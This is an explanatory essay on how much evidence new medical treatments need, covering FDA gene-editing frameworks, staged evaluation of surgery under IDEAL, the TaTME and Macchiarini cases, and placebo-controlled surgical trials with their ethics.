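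Good records of how untreated patients fare can make a tiny study convincing. If only one untreated patient in 20 improves over a year, the chance that all three patients in a study would improve without treatment is 1 in 8,000. If half improve anyway, the chance is 1 in 8. The calculation assumes that the treated patients resemble the untreated ones and that doctors report every case.

Three patients provide much less evidence about safety. Knowing which mutation an editor corrects does not rule out changes elsewhere in a patient's DNA. The FDA therefore expects companies to keep collecting safety data after approval, and an official told reporters that the agency may withdraw a treatment that turns out worse than expected. Withdrawal would not undo the edits in patients already treated.

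The framework also relies on mechanisms for extrapolation. Under the February draft, the FDA could allow a company to add versions of an approved gene editor for mutations not in the original trial. A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), added detail on October 27. The law firm Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that laboratory data would usually be enough for a new version within limits set at approval, if the link between those data and the effects on patients is well understood. Otherwise the agency expects clinical data. This is close to Steel's approach, because the company may skip a trial only where it has good reason to think the cases are alike.

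Critics mostly accept the framework for patients like KJ but worry about how far it will spread. In a comment published as Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), the bioethicists Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the aim. But the draft limits itself to cases where a randomised trial is infeasible, while FDA leaders have said that common diseases could qualify, and Lynch and Joffe fear that including them would lower the agency's standards. They also object that the FDA first announced the policy in a journal article, without the usual public consultation. Ropes & Gray have the opposite concern, that companies can't be sure the FDA will be as flexible as it promises, because it had recently refused several treatments for rare diseases that relied on similar evidence.

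The public comment period on the February draft ended on April 27, and no final version of the framework seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* reports that Prasad and Makary left the agency in the spring, but their successors have continued the work. Both drafts are non-binding.

A related change could affect many more patients. In February 2026 Makary and Prasad announced, again in a journal article, that the FDA would by default accept one good trial plus confirmatory evidence for all new drugs. It had generally expected two trials. Arnold & Porter observe that this shifts the burden within the agency, because companies used to have to justify relying on one trial and reviewers would now have to justify asking for another. Confirmatory evidence can include research on the mechanism. Reviewers may still ask for two trials for several reasons,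 including a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action".

Evidence of mechanism would need to be very strong to replace a second trial. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of success if a drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. A second success then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.8/0.025, or 32. Genetic support that raises a programme's chance of success from 10% to 26% multiplies its odds of success by only about 3. The comparison is rough, because Minikel and colleagues counted drugs that reached the market, which is not the same as drugs that work. Still, genetic support and one trial would be considerably weaker evidence than two good trials. And a new drug as poorly explained as lithium might need a second trial that a better-understood drug could avoid.

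## The view that proof should come in stages, as in new surgery

The FDA decides whether to require one trial or two before a drug goes on sale. Another arrangement, modeled on surgery, would let a few people receive a new treatment on modest evidence and let more receive it only as the evidence improves. The proponent carries the burden of proof throughout, and the standard rises with the number of people exposed.

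The reason for going in stages is that the first patients' results can change what happens to the rest. The number of patients doesn't by itself change the threshold in the rule p < B/(B + H), because treating a thousand patients instead of one multiplies the benefit and the harm equally.

Suppose an operation has a benefit of 1 per patient if it is safe and a harm of 3 if it is not. The threshold is then 25%, but surgeons put the chance that it is unsafe at 40%. Offering it to 1,000 patients at once has an expected value of:

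0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 3,000 = −600

A regulator who could only approve or refuse would refuse. But if surgeons operate on 20 patients first, learn from them whether the operation is safe, and stop if it is not, the expected value is:

0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 60 = 576

Like a permissive default, staged proof works only if the harm shows early and someone can stop the spread. The same is true of releasing an AI model to a few testers first. The first 20 patients also bear an expected loss (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 60 = −12) for the sake of later patients. Surgeons can reduce this loss by choosing people with few alternatives, who have more to gain.

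### Why surgery differs from drugs

Regulators approve implants and instruments, but an operation itself generally needs no marketing licence. A surgeon who devises a new way to remove a tumour with existing tools can often try it without regulators' approval. She answers to her hospital, her professional body and, if things go wrong, the courts.

New operations also change as surgeons repeat them and adjust their incisions, instruments and choice of patients. A drug company, by contrast, settles the formula before its large trials, so every patient gets the same tablet. Olivier, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, reviewed 104 studies of new procedures and devices and counted 425 modifications in 76 of them.

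Results also depend on the surgeon. Surgeons usually improve with practice (the learning curve), so a trial that starts too early may measure their inexperience as much as the operation. *Practical guide to the Idea, Development and Exploration stages* (2016) lists two further obstacles to trials: the quality of surgery varies, and patients and doctors often have strong preferences.

These are reasons to test operations differently from drugs, but they don't make untested operations safer. In Britain, a 2020 independent review led by Baroness Cumberlege found fundamental failings in how new surgery was evaluated and called for scrutiny comparable to that for drugs.

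### When a new operation counts as research

Research on patients normally has to go to an ethics committee, but ordinary treatment does not. The usual source for this distinction is the Belmont Report, which an American national commission published in 1979. It defines practice as intervention designed solely to improve the well-being of an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. Under the report, a committee should review any activity that has an element of research.

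Under this definition, an operation isn't research just because it is new. The report says that radically new procedures should undergo formal research at an early stage, but it leaves it to medical practice committees to insist on this. Two surgeons could therefore perform the same untried operation on similar patients, and only the one who planned to study the results would need ethics approval, even though that surgeon's work would be more useful to later patients.

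Paragraph 37 of the 2024 text of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, sets conditions for using an unproven intervention to help an individual patient. The approved options must be inadequate or ineffective, and the patient must be unable to join a trial. The doctor must first take expert advice, weigh the risks and benefits, and obtain informed consent. The intervention should then be studied in research, and the doctor must record the data and share them when appropriate. The 2024 revision added that doctors must never use such interventions to get around the protections for research participants.

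Even so, paragraph 37 does not require an ethics committee to approve the first use. Expert advice is a weaker check, because the surgeon can choose whom to ask.

As a further check in the United Kingdom, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service, has assessed the safety and efficacy of new procedures since 2002. A doctor who wants to try a procedure that NICE has not assessed should first get approval from the hospital's governance committee. NICE's advisers consider the published evidence and specialists' opinions, then consult the public. They can recommend normal use, use with special arrangements for consent and record-keeping, use only in research, or no use at all. Doctors must take this guidance fully into account, but they remain responsible for deciding what suits each patient.

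### The five stages of IDEAL

In 2009 a group that had been meeting at Balliol College, Oxford, published IDEAL, a scheme for testing new operations in five stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) updated the scheme, and *Progress in clinical research in surgery and IDEAL* (McCulloch, Feinberg and colleagues) set out how many patients and surgeons to expect at each stage.

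| Stage | Question | Patients and study | What surgeons must report | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | Fewer than ten, highly selected; case reports | The technique, how they chose patients, and all adverse events | It works technically, seems safe and might help |
| 2a. Development | Is the operation stable enough for others to copy? | A few tens, usually in one hospital; a small study planned in advance | Every case in order, with each change and the reason for it | Surgeons intend no more major changes |
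| 2b. Exploration | Have they dealt with whatever might prevent a good randomised trial? | Often over 100, in several hospitals; a joint study or pilot trial | Size of the effect, learning curves, and differences between patient groups | Agreement on the operation, patients, comparison and main outcome, and willingness to randomise |
| 3. Assessment | How does it compare with current practice? | Many, in several hospitals; normally a randomised trial | All relevant results, under a registered protocol | Valid evidence on how well it works, and a list of harms to watch for |
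| 4. Long-term study | Are there rare or late harms, or changes in use? | Everyone eligible; a registry | Late results, rare harms and spread to new kinds of patient | None; monitoring continues |

Before stage 1, surgeons should do any feasible laboratory or animal study that could reveal an avoidable risk to the first patient. Stage 3 usually compares the new operation with the best existing treatment, though it can instead use placebo surgery, which leaves out the step believed to work.

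The information patients receive before consenting should change with the evidence. At stage 2a, for example, they should hear how the first few patients fared and that nobody can yet reliably estimate the risks. Hirst and colleagues want planned first operations to follow local hospital and ethics rules, and research ethics committees to review studies at stages 2a, 2b and 3. They also want an independent group to watch the results from stage 2a onwards, particularly for risky procedures. But IDEAL is a set of recommendations, and Hirst and colleagues can't stop a surgeon who skips a stage.

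### One operation through all five stages

Surgeons treat many rectal cancers by removing the rectum and the fatty tissue around it. A low tumour in a narrow pelvis is hard to reach from the abdomen, so in transanal total mesorectal excision (TaTME) the surgeon also works upwards from the anus. She closes the bowel with a purse-string stitch and then cuts through its wall. If the stitch leaks, cancer cells may spill into the pelvis.

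After practising on human cadavers and pigs, surgeons from Barcelona and Boston performed the operation at the Hospital Clinic of Barcelona on November 9, 2009. The patient, a 76-year-old woman, went home on the fourth day, and the removed tissue had no cancer at its edges. This was stage 1, and it showed that the operation was possible.

Penna, Hirst and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical integration and evolution of transanal total mesorectal excision*, described 29 operations in Oxford as a stage 2a study. The surgeons changed the port they worked through, added a device that kept the pelvis inflated and cleared smoke, and altered how they rejoined the bowel. After 20 cases they began operating with two teams at once, which saved time. Other hospitals could learn from each of these changes, but the brief report gives no figures for how often the cancer returned.

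Surgeons elsewhere adopted the operation before stage 2b was finished. Van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues (2020), in *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation*, put the number of hospitals using it worldwide at more than 300. Yet Fearnhead, Acheson and colleagues (2020), in *The ACPGBI recommends pause for reflection on transanal total mesorectal excision*, wrote that the operation was only then moving from stage 2 to stage 3. They spoke for the British and Irish association of bowel surgeons, which had promoted training and required surgeons to enter cases in a registry. That registry held records of 513 patients from 42 British hospitals, 28 of which had performed fewer than ten operations each.

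The early results were reassuring, with surgeons leaving cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in only about 4% of cases. But in Norway, cancer returned near the original site in 12 of 157 patients, often in several places at once. The estimated rate of these recurrences at 2.4 years was 11.6%, compared with 2.4% for other patients in the national registry, even though the TaTME patients had tumours with a better outlook. Norwegian surgeons suspended the operation.

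In the Netherlands, van Oostendorp and colleagues examined the first ten patients at each of 12 hospitals, where an experienced surgeon had assisted with the first five operations. Cancer returned locally in 12 of the 120 patients, although surgeons had removed tissue of good quality in every case. The researchers also matched 109 of these patients, whose removed tissue all had clear edges, to similar patients who had had keyhole surgery through the abdomen. The recurrence rate was 8.3% in the first group and 1.8% in the keyhole group, so clear edges were a poor guide to whether the operation was safe.

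The timing was also bad for a staged approach. A typical hospital took 12.5 months to get from its first operation to its tenth, while recurrences appeared after a median of 15.9 months. Many hospitals would have finished their first ten cases before seeing a recurrence.

Surgeons disagreed about the cause of the recurrences. The Norwegian researchers blamed the technique, because recurrences had occurred at all four of the Norwegian hospitals that did the operation most. The Dutch researchers suspected poor execution. At four hospitals that continued doing the operation, the recurrence rate was 15.0% in the first ten patients at each, 4.2% in cases 11 to 40, and 3.8% after that. Only six of those first patients had recurrences, and later patients had probably had less time for cancer to return. But *The learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer*, an audit of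 624 Dutch patients, also found that experience predicted recurrence after allowing for how advanced the cancer was.

The Norwegian figures fit the Dutch explanation better than they first appear to. The four busiest Norwegian hospitals had each done 32 to 57 operations. At the Dutch rates, a hospital with 45 cases would have about three recurrences, or 6.6%, close to Norway's overall 7.6%.

If inexperience was the cause, the harm grew with the number of hospitals as well as the number of patients. If 300 hospitals each treated ten patients, cancer would return in 300 of the 3,000 at the early Dutch rate of 10%, compared with 120 at the experienced hospitals' rate of 4%. Limiting how many hospitals could start at once would have prevented more of this harm than limiting cases per hospital. In 2020 Fearnhead and colleagues recommended closing the British training programme to new sites and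 concentrating the operation in busy hospitals.

They also warned against overreacting. In the early 1990s surgeons abandoned keyhole surgery for bowel cancer because tumours had appeared where the instruments went in. The fear proved unfounded once surgeons changed how they removed the tissue, so stopping at the first sign of harm can also mean wrongly refusing an operation.

Randomised trials, which make up stage 3, have since reported results. *Essential Updates 2024–2026* (Kagawa and Kinugasa, 2026) reports that 82.1% of patients in the TaLaR trial were alive without cancer three years after TaTME, compared with 79.4% after keyhole surgery from the abdomen. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points worse to 8 points better. That met the trial's target of ruling out a result more than 10 points worse, but the target was lenient and the hospitals were experienced.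 *Quality of life, bowel dysfunction, and long-term oncological outcomes*, a smaller trial of 101 patients, found no significant difference in local recurrence, but its estimate is consistent with anything from about a quarter of the risk to ten times the risk.

Long-term records, the evidence for stage 4, are more encouraging where surgeons are experienced. *Association of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision With Local Recurrence of Rectal Cancer* covers 608 patients at eight busy Canadian hospitals and estimates a 96% chance of no local recurrence after three years. In December 2021, however, NICE's *Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer* judged the evidence on efficacy adequate but the evidence on safety inconsistent, and advised using the operation only in research. NICE reissued that advice unchanged in January 2026. Kagawa and Kinugasa would reserve the operation for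 low tumours that are truly hard to reach.

### Randomising the first patient

The IDEAL recommendations reject randomisation from the first patient, partly because of the learning curve. Suppose a new operation causes serious complications in 20% of patients during each surgeon's first 20 cases and in 5% after that, compared with 10% for the old operation. If every surgeon in the trial performs 40 new operations, the average is 12.5%, so the new operation looks worse than the old one even though it is safer once surgeons have mastered it. The technique may also change so much during the trial that nobody can say which version was tested.

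Surgeons also need early results to design a useful trial. Hirst and colleagues describe a 20-hospital study of women with fibroids (benign growths in the womb) who chose between removal of the womb, removal of the growths and focused ultrasound. Complications and short-term recovery differed so much between treatments that researchers could not reasonably treat them as open questions in a trial. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to find a difference. But nobody knew how often the growths returned, so a trial could usefully test that.

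The American physician Thomas Chalmers argued in the 1970s that doctors should randomise from the first patient. He thought that doctors otherwise make up their minds from uncontrolled early cases, before anyone has good evidence. If the first results look good, they come to regard the old treatment as inferior and will not assign patients to it by chance. They may also abandon a useful treatment after bad results that arose only because the first patients were unusually ill. Early patients are also the most likely to suffer from an unknown harm, and randomisation would give half of them the established treatment instead.

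The marrow transplants for breast cancer support Chalmers, since early enthusiasm made it hard to recruit patients for the randomised trials. He also has an answer to the learning-curve objection, which is that the 12.5% complication rate in the example is the rate patients would face while surgeons learned, so a health service needs to know it when deciding whether to introduce the operation.

TaTME gives him less support. Fearnhead and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2012 surgeons in Bordeaux randomly assigned 100 patients to rectal surgery from below or from the abdomen. Early randomisation was possible. But the five-year local recurrence rate after surgery from below was only 3%, so surgeons had no warning from the trial of what happened when less experienced hospitals took up the operation.

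Hirst and colleagues accept part of Chalmers's argument. They want the trial to begin soon after the technique is stable and before it spreads, while experts still disagree about which treatment is better. Surgeons can also randomise earlier by assigning patients at random to surgeons who each perform only the operation they know best. This makes the comparison fairer, but it still requires a surgeon who has already mastered the new operation.

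### How surgeons use the scheme

Richards, Cousins and colleagues examined 48 papers whose authors said they had followed IDEAL (*Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*, 2024). Of these, 42 were case series or single case studies, and 41 came from a single hospital. IDEAL is meant to lead to a comparison with existing treatment, but few of these papers provided one, though there are good reasons why many new operations never reach a trial.

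The papers' ethical oversight was uneven. Eighteen reported formal research approval and 13 reported local approval, often without making clear what it involved. Five stated that approval had not been needed or obtained, and 12 did not mention it. Some of those 12 studies may have had approval, but readers can't check.

None of the papers defined terms such as "innovation" or "novel", and some described the same procedure as both new and established. This matters because the stage determines how much evidence and review an operation needs, and surgeons choose the stage themselves. Olivier and colleagues found one 37-patient study that its authors had placed at stage 1, and another whose authors had placed the first three patients at stage 2a. Richards and colleagues suggest classifying operations by how much is known about their risks rather than how new they seem. A surgeon would then have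 to cite evidence before claiming a later stage.

These papers probably show IDEAL at its best, because their authors knew about it. *Quality of reporting of robot-assisted cholecystectomy in relation to the IDEAL recommendations* covers 90 studies of robot-assisted gallbladder removal, none of which mentioned IDEAL. Only three were randomised trials, and 51 reported ethical approval.

McCulloch and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop IDEAL, think it has improved surgical research only slightly. They compared samples of studies from 2000–04 and 2010–14. The share of randomised trials that dealt with learning curves rose from 5 in 25 to 11 in 25, but only 4 in 25 early development studies described changes to the procedure in each period. They blame incentives, because a surgeon can publish a case series from old records quickly and cheaply, and it still helps her career.

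Failures are especially likely to go unreported. Three of the seven Norwegian hospitals that tried TaTME gave it up after five cases, before the national review. Hirst and colleagues want surgeons to register every first operation, including the unsuccessful ones. They also propose legal protection like that for transport accident investigations, since surgeons may fear lawsuits.

### The artificial windpipes

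The case of the Italian surgeon Paolo Macchiarini shows how badly the first stage can go wrong. In June 2011, at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, he operated on Andemariam Beyene, an Eritrean student living in Iceland who had a tumour in his windpipe. Macchiarini replaced the windpipe with a plastic tube seeded with cells from Beyene's bone marrow, which he expected to grow into a living lining.

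He had little evidence that they would. He had previously transplanted windpipes from dead donors, after stripping out the donor's cells and adding the patient's own, but those were made of human tissue. Nobody had tested the plastic version in animals first. Animal tests could have shown whether the tube healed into place and grew a lining. Under IDEAL, surgeons are expected to investigate avoidable risks of this kind before the first patient.

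The team did not seek approval from a research ethics board. The hospital treated the operation as care for a patient who had no other options, although Macchiarini and his colleagues later published it as a "proof-of-concept study". An inquiry for the hospital, led by the physician Kjell Asplund, concluded in 2016 that the operations should have gone through ethics review.

The paper appeared in *The Lancet* in November 2011 and described Beyene as doing well after five months. That month Macchiarini gave a plastic windpipe to a second patient, Christopher Lyles, who died the following March. A third Stockholm patient, Yesim Cetir, received one in August 2012. Beyene died in January 2014. Cetir needed a great many further procedures and died in 2017. In all, eight people in Sweden, Russia and the United States received plastic windpipes from Macchiarini. Seven have died, though not every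 death is clearly linked to the implant, and surgeons removed the eighth patient's implant.

Four doctors at the Karolinska complained in 2014 that Macchiarini's papers misrepresented how patients were doing. The Karolinska Institute, the university that employed him, cleared him in 2015, then reopened the case and found him guilty of misconduct in 2018. *The Lancet* retracted the 2011 paper. In 2023 a Swedish appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on the three Stockholm patients. It rejected his claim that he had acted in an emergency, finding that the first two could have lived for a considerable time without the operation.

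Eight patients is within IDEAL's limit for stage 1, so that limit would not have protected them. Macchiarini himself judged whether the first operation had gone well enough to justify the second, and other doctors had to rely on his account of it. An independent group with access to the patients' records could have checked his account against Beyene's condition before anyone else received a plastic windpipe.

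## Do operations that seem to work beat a placebo operation?

An independent check of patients' records can show that they are getting worse, as Macchiarini's were. But when accurate records show patients getting better, the operation may not be the cause. For many operations, the main evidence of a benefit is that patients felt better afterwards, yet people who argue about unexplained treatments often assume that the treatment works and ask what else its promoter must show.

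Surgeons can test that evidence with placebo surgery, which IDEAL allows at its Assessment stage. Patients don't know whether they had the real operation or the sham, so both groups should expect the same relief. Any lasting difference between them should therefore come from the step left out of the sham.

### Why patients improve after useless operations

Many painful conditions get better by themselves. If 40 of every 100 people with a sore shoulder would recover within a year anyway, a surgeon who performs a useless operation on 100 of them will see about 40 recover.

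When symptoms come and go, an unusually bad month is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a woman's knee pain is equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70 on a 100-point scale in any month, so it averages 50. She sees a surgeon only when it reaches 70. If the operation has no effect, her pain afterwards will still average 50, and the surgeon will record an average improvement of 20 points.

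Surgeons also choose their patients, and fitter patients do better whatever the treatment. This happened with marrow transplants for breast cancer. Patients who do badly may go to another hospital and disappear from the first surgeon's records.

Finally, people who expect relief may feel less pain, or may report less pain to a surgeon they like. An operation is an impressive event, and the patient also gets rest, sedation and a lot of attention.

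A randomised trial that leaves one group without surgery deals with most of these problems, because natural recovery and regression to the mean affect both groups equally. But the patients in that group know they had no surgery, so only a sham operation can balance the two groups' expectations.

### Tying off an artery

In the 1950s surgeons treated angina, chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart, by tying off the internal mammary arteries, which run down the inside of the chest wall. They hoped the blocked blood would flow into the heart's own arteries instead. The operation needed only small cuts under local anaesthetic, and many patients reported great relief.

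*An Evaluation of Internal-Mammary-Artery Ligation by a Double-Blind Technic* (Cobb, Thomas and colleagues, 1959) compared tying the internal mammary arteries with a sham operation. According to *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016), the surgeons tied the arteries in eight patients and made only the skin incisions in nine. Five patients in each group reported significant improvement. Only two of the 17 did better on exercise tests, and both had received the sham.

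A second trial, in Kansas, gave a similar result. *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*, by Dimond, Kittle and Crockett, reports on 18 patients. Five had the sham operation, and all five improved markedly. One had been taking fifteen nitroglycerin tablets a day. Afterwards he needed perhaps one a week and believed he was cured. Another said he had felt the difference the moment the surgeon tied the arteries. A third told his doctors that he felt much better, but died suddenly the next day. Across the whole trial, 15 patients had lasting relief, and 13 of them still had abnormal heart tracings when they exercised.

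The two trials had only 35 patients in total, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. They provided much stronger evidence that patients could improve dramatically without the step that was supposed to help them.

Swiss cardiologists tested a modern version in *Clinical Efficacy of Permanent Internal Mammary Artery Occlusion in Chronic Coronary Syndrome* (Bigler, Kieninger-Gräfitsch and colleagues, 2024). They assigned 50 patients to have one of the arteries plugged and 51 to a sham procedure. After six weeks, the first group could exercise for 23 seconds longer than before and the sham group for 4 seconds longer, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.44). They had stopped the trial well short of the planned 246 patients because recruitment was slow.

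The researchers also briefly blocked a coronary artery in each patient and measured how much blood reached the heart by other routes. This flow rose in the treated group and fell in the sham group, and more of the treated patients were free of chest pain during the test. The surgeons of the 1950s may therefore have been partly right about the mechanism. But the treated group started with a lower flow index than the sham group (0.120 compared with 0.168), and the two groups finished close together (0.142 and 0.126), so regression to the mean could explain some of the change.

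### Washing out arthritic knees

American surgeons were performing arthroscopy on more than 650,000 arthritic knees a year, at about $5,000 each, by the time researchers tested it against a placebo. The surgeon inserts a camera through a small cut and washes out the joint (lavage), and sometimes also trims and smooths the damaged tissue (débridement). About half the patients in uncontrolled studies reported relief, but nobody could explain how the operation produced it.

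In *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 180 patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston to lavage, débridement or a placebo operation. For the placebo, the surgeon made three one-centimetre cuts in the skin but put nothing into the joint. He asked for his instruments, moved the knee and splashed salt water so that a drowsy patient would hear the usual sounds. The pretence succeeded. Two weeks later, only about 14% of the placebo group guessed that they had had the placebo, compared with 13% of the other patients.

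| Average knee pain (0 to 100, higher is worse) | Placebo | Lavage | Débridement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 48.9 | 54.8 | 51.7 |
| After two years | 51.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 |

Neither operation beat the placebo at any point in the two years. A trial that is too small can miss a real benefit, so Moseley and colleagues also checked whether their confidence intervals excluded a benefit large enough for patients to notice. They did in 72 of 84 comparisons across six measures of pain and movement.

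Patients who had débridement walked and climbed stairs more slowly than the placebo group at two weeks and at one year. That might be a real harm, but a few such differences will appear by chance among so many comparisons. One surgeon performed every operation, and more than nine in ten patients were men, so the trial is weaker evidence about other surgeons and about women.

### Fetal cells for Parkinson's disease

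Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. In the 1990s several groups of doctors transplanted dopamine cells from aborted embryos into patients' brains, and their early, uncontrolled trials looked promising.

Curt Freed and his colleagues reported the first controlled trial in *Transplantation of embryonic dopamine neurons for severe Parkinson's disease* (2001). They assigned 40 patients, who had lived with the disease for an average of 14 years, to a transplant or a sham operation. Surgeons drilled four small holes in every patient's skull but passed needles into the brains of only 20 (Leff, 2001).

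The transplanted cells grew new fibres in 17 of those 20 patients, which supported the first part of the theory. But after a year, the recipients did not rate their condition significantly better than the sham group rated theirs. Standard tests of movement showed a benefit in patients aged 60 or under. Five transplant recipients later developed uncontrolled movements, a serious harm that the early trials gave little reason to expect.

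The result in younger patients may be real, since a younger brain might make better use of new cells. But it comes from about half of the trial's 40 patients, and a treatment that fails overall will sometimes appear to work in one subgroup by chance.

### Stents for angina

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery. Its mechanism seems obvious, because a wider artery carries more blood to the heart. But until 2017, the evidence that stents relieve stable angina (chest pain that comes on with exertion) came from trials in which patients knew whether they had received a stent.

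The cardiologist Rasha Al-Lamee and her colleagues then ran ORBITA, in which patients took a full course of angina drugs before either a stent or a placebo procedure. Cardiovascular News' *PCI improves angina symptoms without medication in ORBITA-2 trial* reports that stents improved neither exercise tolerance nor chest pain more than the placebo did. The drugs may already have relieved most of the pain, so Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023) stopped them first in the second trial, reported in *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*. Patients listened to music through headphones and were so heavily sedated that they did not respond to speech or touch.

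| | ORBITA (2017) | ORBITA-2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 200 | 301 |
| Angina drugs | Full treatment | Stopped, then restarted only if needed |
| Follow-up after the procedure | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Extra exercise time with a stent (95% confidence interval) | 16.6 seconds (−8.9 to 42.0) | 59.5 seconds (16.0 to 103.0) |

In ORBITA-2, stents relieved angina better than a placebo procedure. Patients with stents averaged 0.3 attacks a day, compared with 0.7 in the placebo group, and 40% were free of angina at the end, compared with 15%. The American College of Cardiology's *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2023) notes that the trial was too short and too small to measure effects on outcomes such as death.

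The two trials are compatible because they tested different uses of stents. A stent is a reasonable alternative to drugs for relieving pain, but someone whose drugs already work well may gain little from adding one. Whoever sets the burden of proof for an operation therefore has to specify what it must beat. ORBITA-2 also shows that a placebo trial can confirm a benefit that critics had begun to doubt.

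### Totals from the reviews

*Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery* (Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues, 2014) analysed 53 placebo-controlled trials. Patients in the placebo group improved in 39 of them. Surgery did better than the placebo in 26 trials, usually by a small margin, and no better in the other 27.

These totals do not show that half of all operations are useless, because some of the trials were too small to detect a real benefit and researchers mostly run such trials on operations they already doubt. An operation with an obvious effect, such as stitching a cut artery to stop the bleeding, doesn't need a sham comparison. The proportion also depends on what counts as placebo surgery. *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2016) used a stricter definition and found only ten trials, eight of which failed to show that surgery was superior.

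The newer review by Karjalainen, Heikkinen and colleagues (2022), *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials*, covers 100 trials, 62 of them with a placebo group. On average, patients improved two-thirds as much after placebo surgery as after the real operation.

Patients in the placebo groups improved by 0.74 standard deviations, the usual unit for combining results from different scales. Expectation seems to account for little of that. In the three trials that also had a group without surgery, the placebo patients did only 0.13 standard deviations better than that group, so most of the improvement probably came from natural recovery and regression to the mean. The 0.13 estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.51, so a sizeable placebo effect remains possible for some operations.

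If expectation usually matters little, ordinary randomised trials should give much the same results as placebo trials, and Karjalainen and colleagues found that they mostly did. One exception was vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured spinal bone. It looked much better in trials without a placebo. The reviewers conclude that researchers can skip the placebo trial if ordinary trials have consistently found no worthwhile benefit. A placebo trial is most useful when ordinary trials disagree or suggest a small benefit.

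### The effect before the mechanism

Before the Houston trial, a surgeon might have studied the debris and enzymes that lavage flushes out of the joint to explain why arthroscopy relieved arthritis. But the operation itself probably has no such effect. Promoters of operations like this should first show that the effect exists before trying to explain it.

A good account of the mechanism can't replace testing against a placebo. The transplanted cells in Freed's trial grew and the stents in Al-Lamee's trial opened arteries, but neither trial showed an overall benefit on its main measure. In the earlier CAST trial, drugs that steadied the heartbeat increased deaths. The evidence for lithium is stronger than the evidence for arthroscopy because lithium has outperformed a placebo, so researchers looking for its mechanism have a real effect to explain.

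Mistaking natural improvement for a benefit of the operation also sets the standard of proof too low. Suppose patients improve by 3 units after an operation that would do 9 units of harm if it proved unsafe. Under the rule p < B/(B + H), a surgeon who credits the operation with the whole improvement will accept up to a 25% chance that it is unsafe (3/12). If two-thirds of the improvement would have happened anyway, B is only 1, and the limit falls to 10% (1/10).

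### Cutting a patient for no benefit

The transplants for Parkinson's disease provoked the main ethical dispute about placebo surgery. In 1999 the philosopher Ruth Macklin argued that doctors must not expose some patients to the risks of surgery without any prospect of benefit, just to make a trial more rigorous. Unlike a sugar pill, a sham operation can cause an infection or a bad reaction to the sedative. According to *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of surgery*, by Savulescu, Wartolowska and Carr, Macklin considered such a trial unethical unless doctors could recommend the placebo procedure as a treatment in its own right. She also feared that such trials would damage patients' trust.

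London, who wants medical software to be shown to work in trials, joined the statistician Joseph Kadane in opposing placebo surgery because it is invasive and risky. These positions are consistent, since a person can put test results before explanations and still think that some tests are unethical.

Sam Horng and Franklin Miller replied in 2002 that Macklin was judging research by the rules of treatment. A doctor treating a patient should do only what is good for that patient, but researchers already ask volunteers to undergo biopsies and spinal taps that do nothing for them. The value of the knowledge can justify such risks within limits. Horng and Miller require that:

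1. The research answers a valuable clinical question.
2. The researchers need a placebo to answer it.
3. They have made the risk of the placebo as small as possible.
4. That risk stays below a fixed ceiling.
5. The knowledge is worth the risk.
6. Patients know about the pretence and agree to it.

Cobb's trial does not meet the last condition, because his patients did not know that they were in a controlled trial or that they might get a sham operation. Moseley's patients had to write in their medical records that they might receive only placebo surgery, which would not help their arthritis. Of 324 eligible patients, 144 declined to take part, which suggests that people felt free to refuse.

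The arthroscopy trial probably meets the other conditions too. It gave 60 people three small cuts and a sedative, while surgeons were performing the real operation 650,000 times a year. If one in 1,000 of those operations caused a serious complication, 650 people a year would be injured. If the operation was useless, every patient would be taking that risk for no benefit, without having agreed to do so and without anyone learning from it.

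Hostiuc and colleagues answer that this kind of arithmetic can leave out a harm. Patients who come to believe that doctors will sacrifice them for the good of others may avoid hospitals, and this could do more harm than the trial prevents. The objection is stronger against secret sham operations than against disclosed ones. Even with consent, the transplant trial is harder to defend than the knee trial, because drilling into a skull is more dangerous than cutting the skin of a knee and fewer patients stood to gain from the answer.

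Researchers can sometimes make the placebo useful to the patient. In a British trial of surgery for shoulder pain, surgeons examined the joint with a camera in two groups but removed the suspected spur of bone in only one. Specialists only monitored a third group, which had no operation. Savulescu and colleagues note that patients in the placebo group could get the right treatment if the camera revealed a different problem. Removing the bone was no more effective than the examination alone, according to *Challenging traditional research*.

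### Equipoise

A surgeon who is sure that an operation works has a further objection to any randomised trial. She believes one group will get worse care, so letting chance decide which of her patients get it seems like a betrayal.

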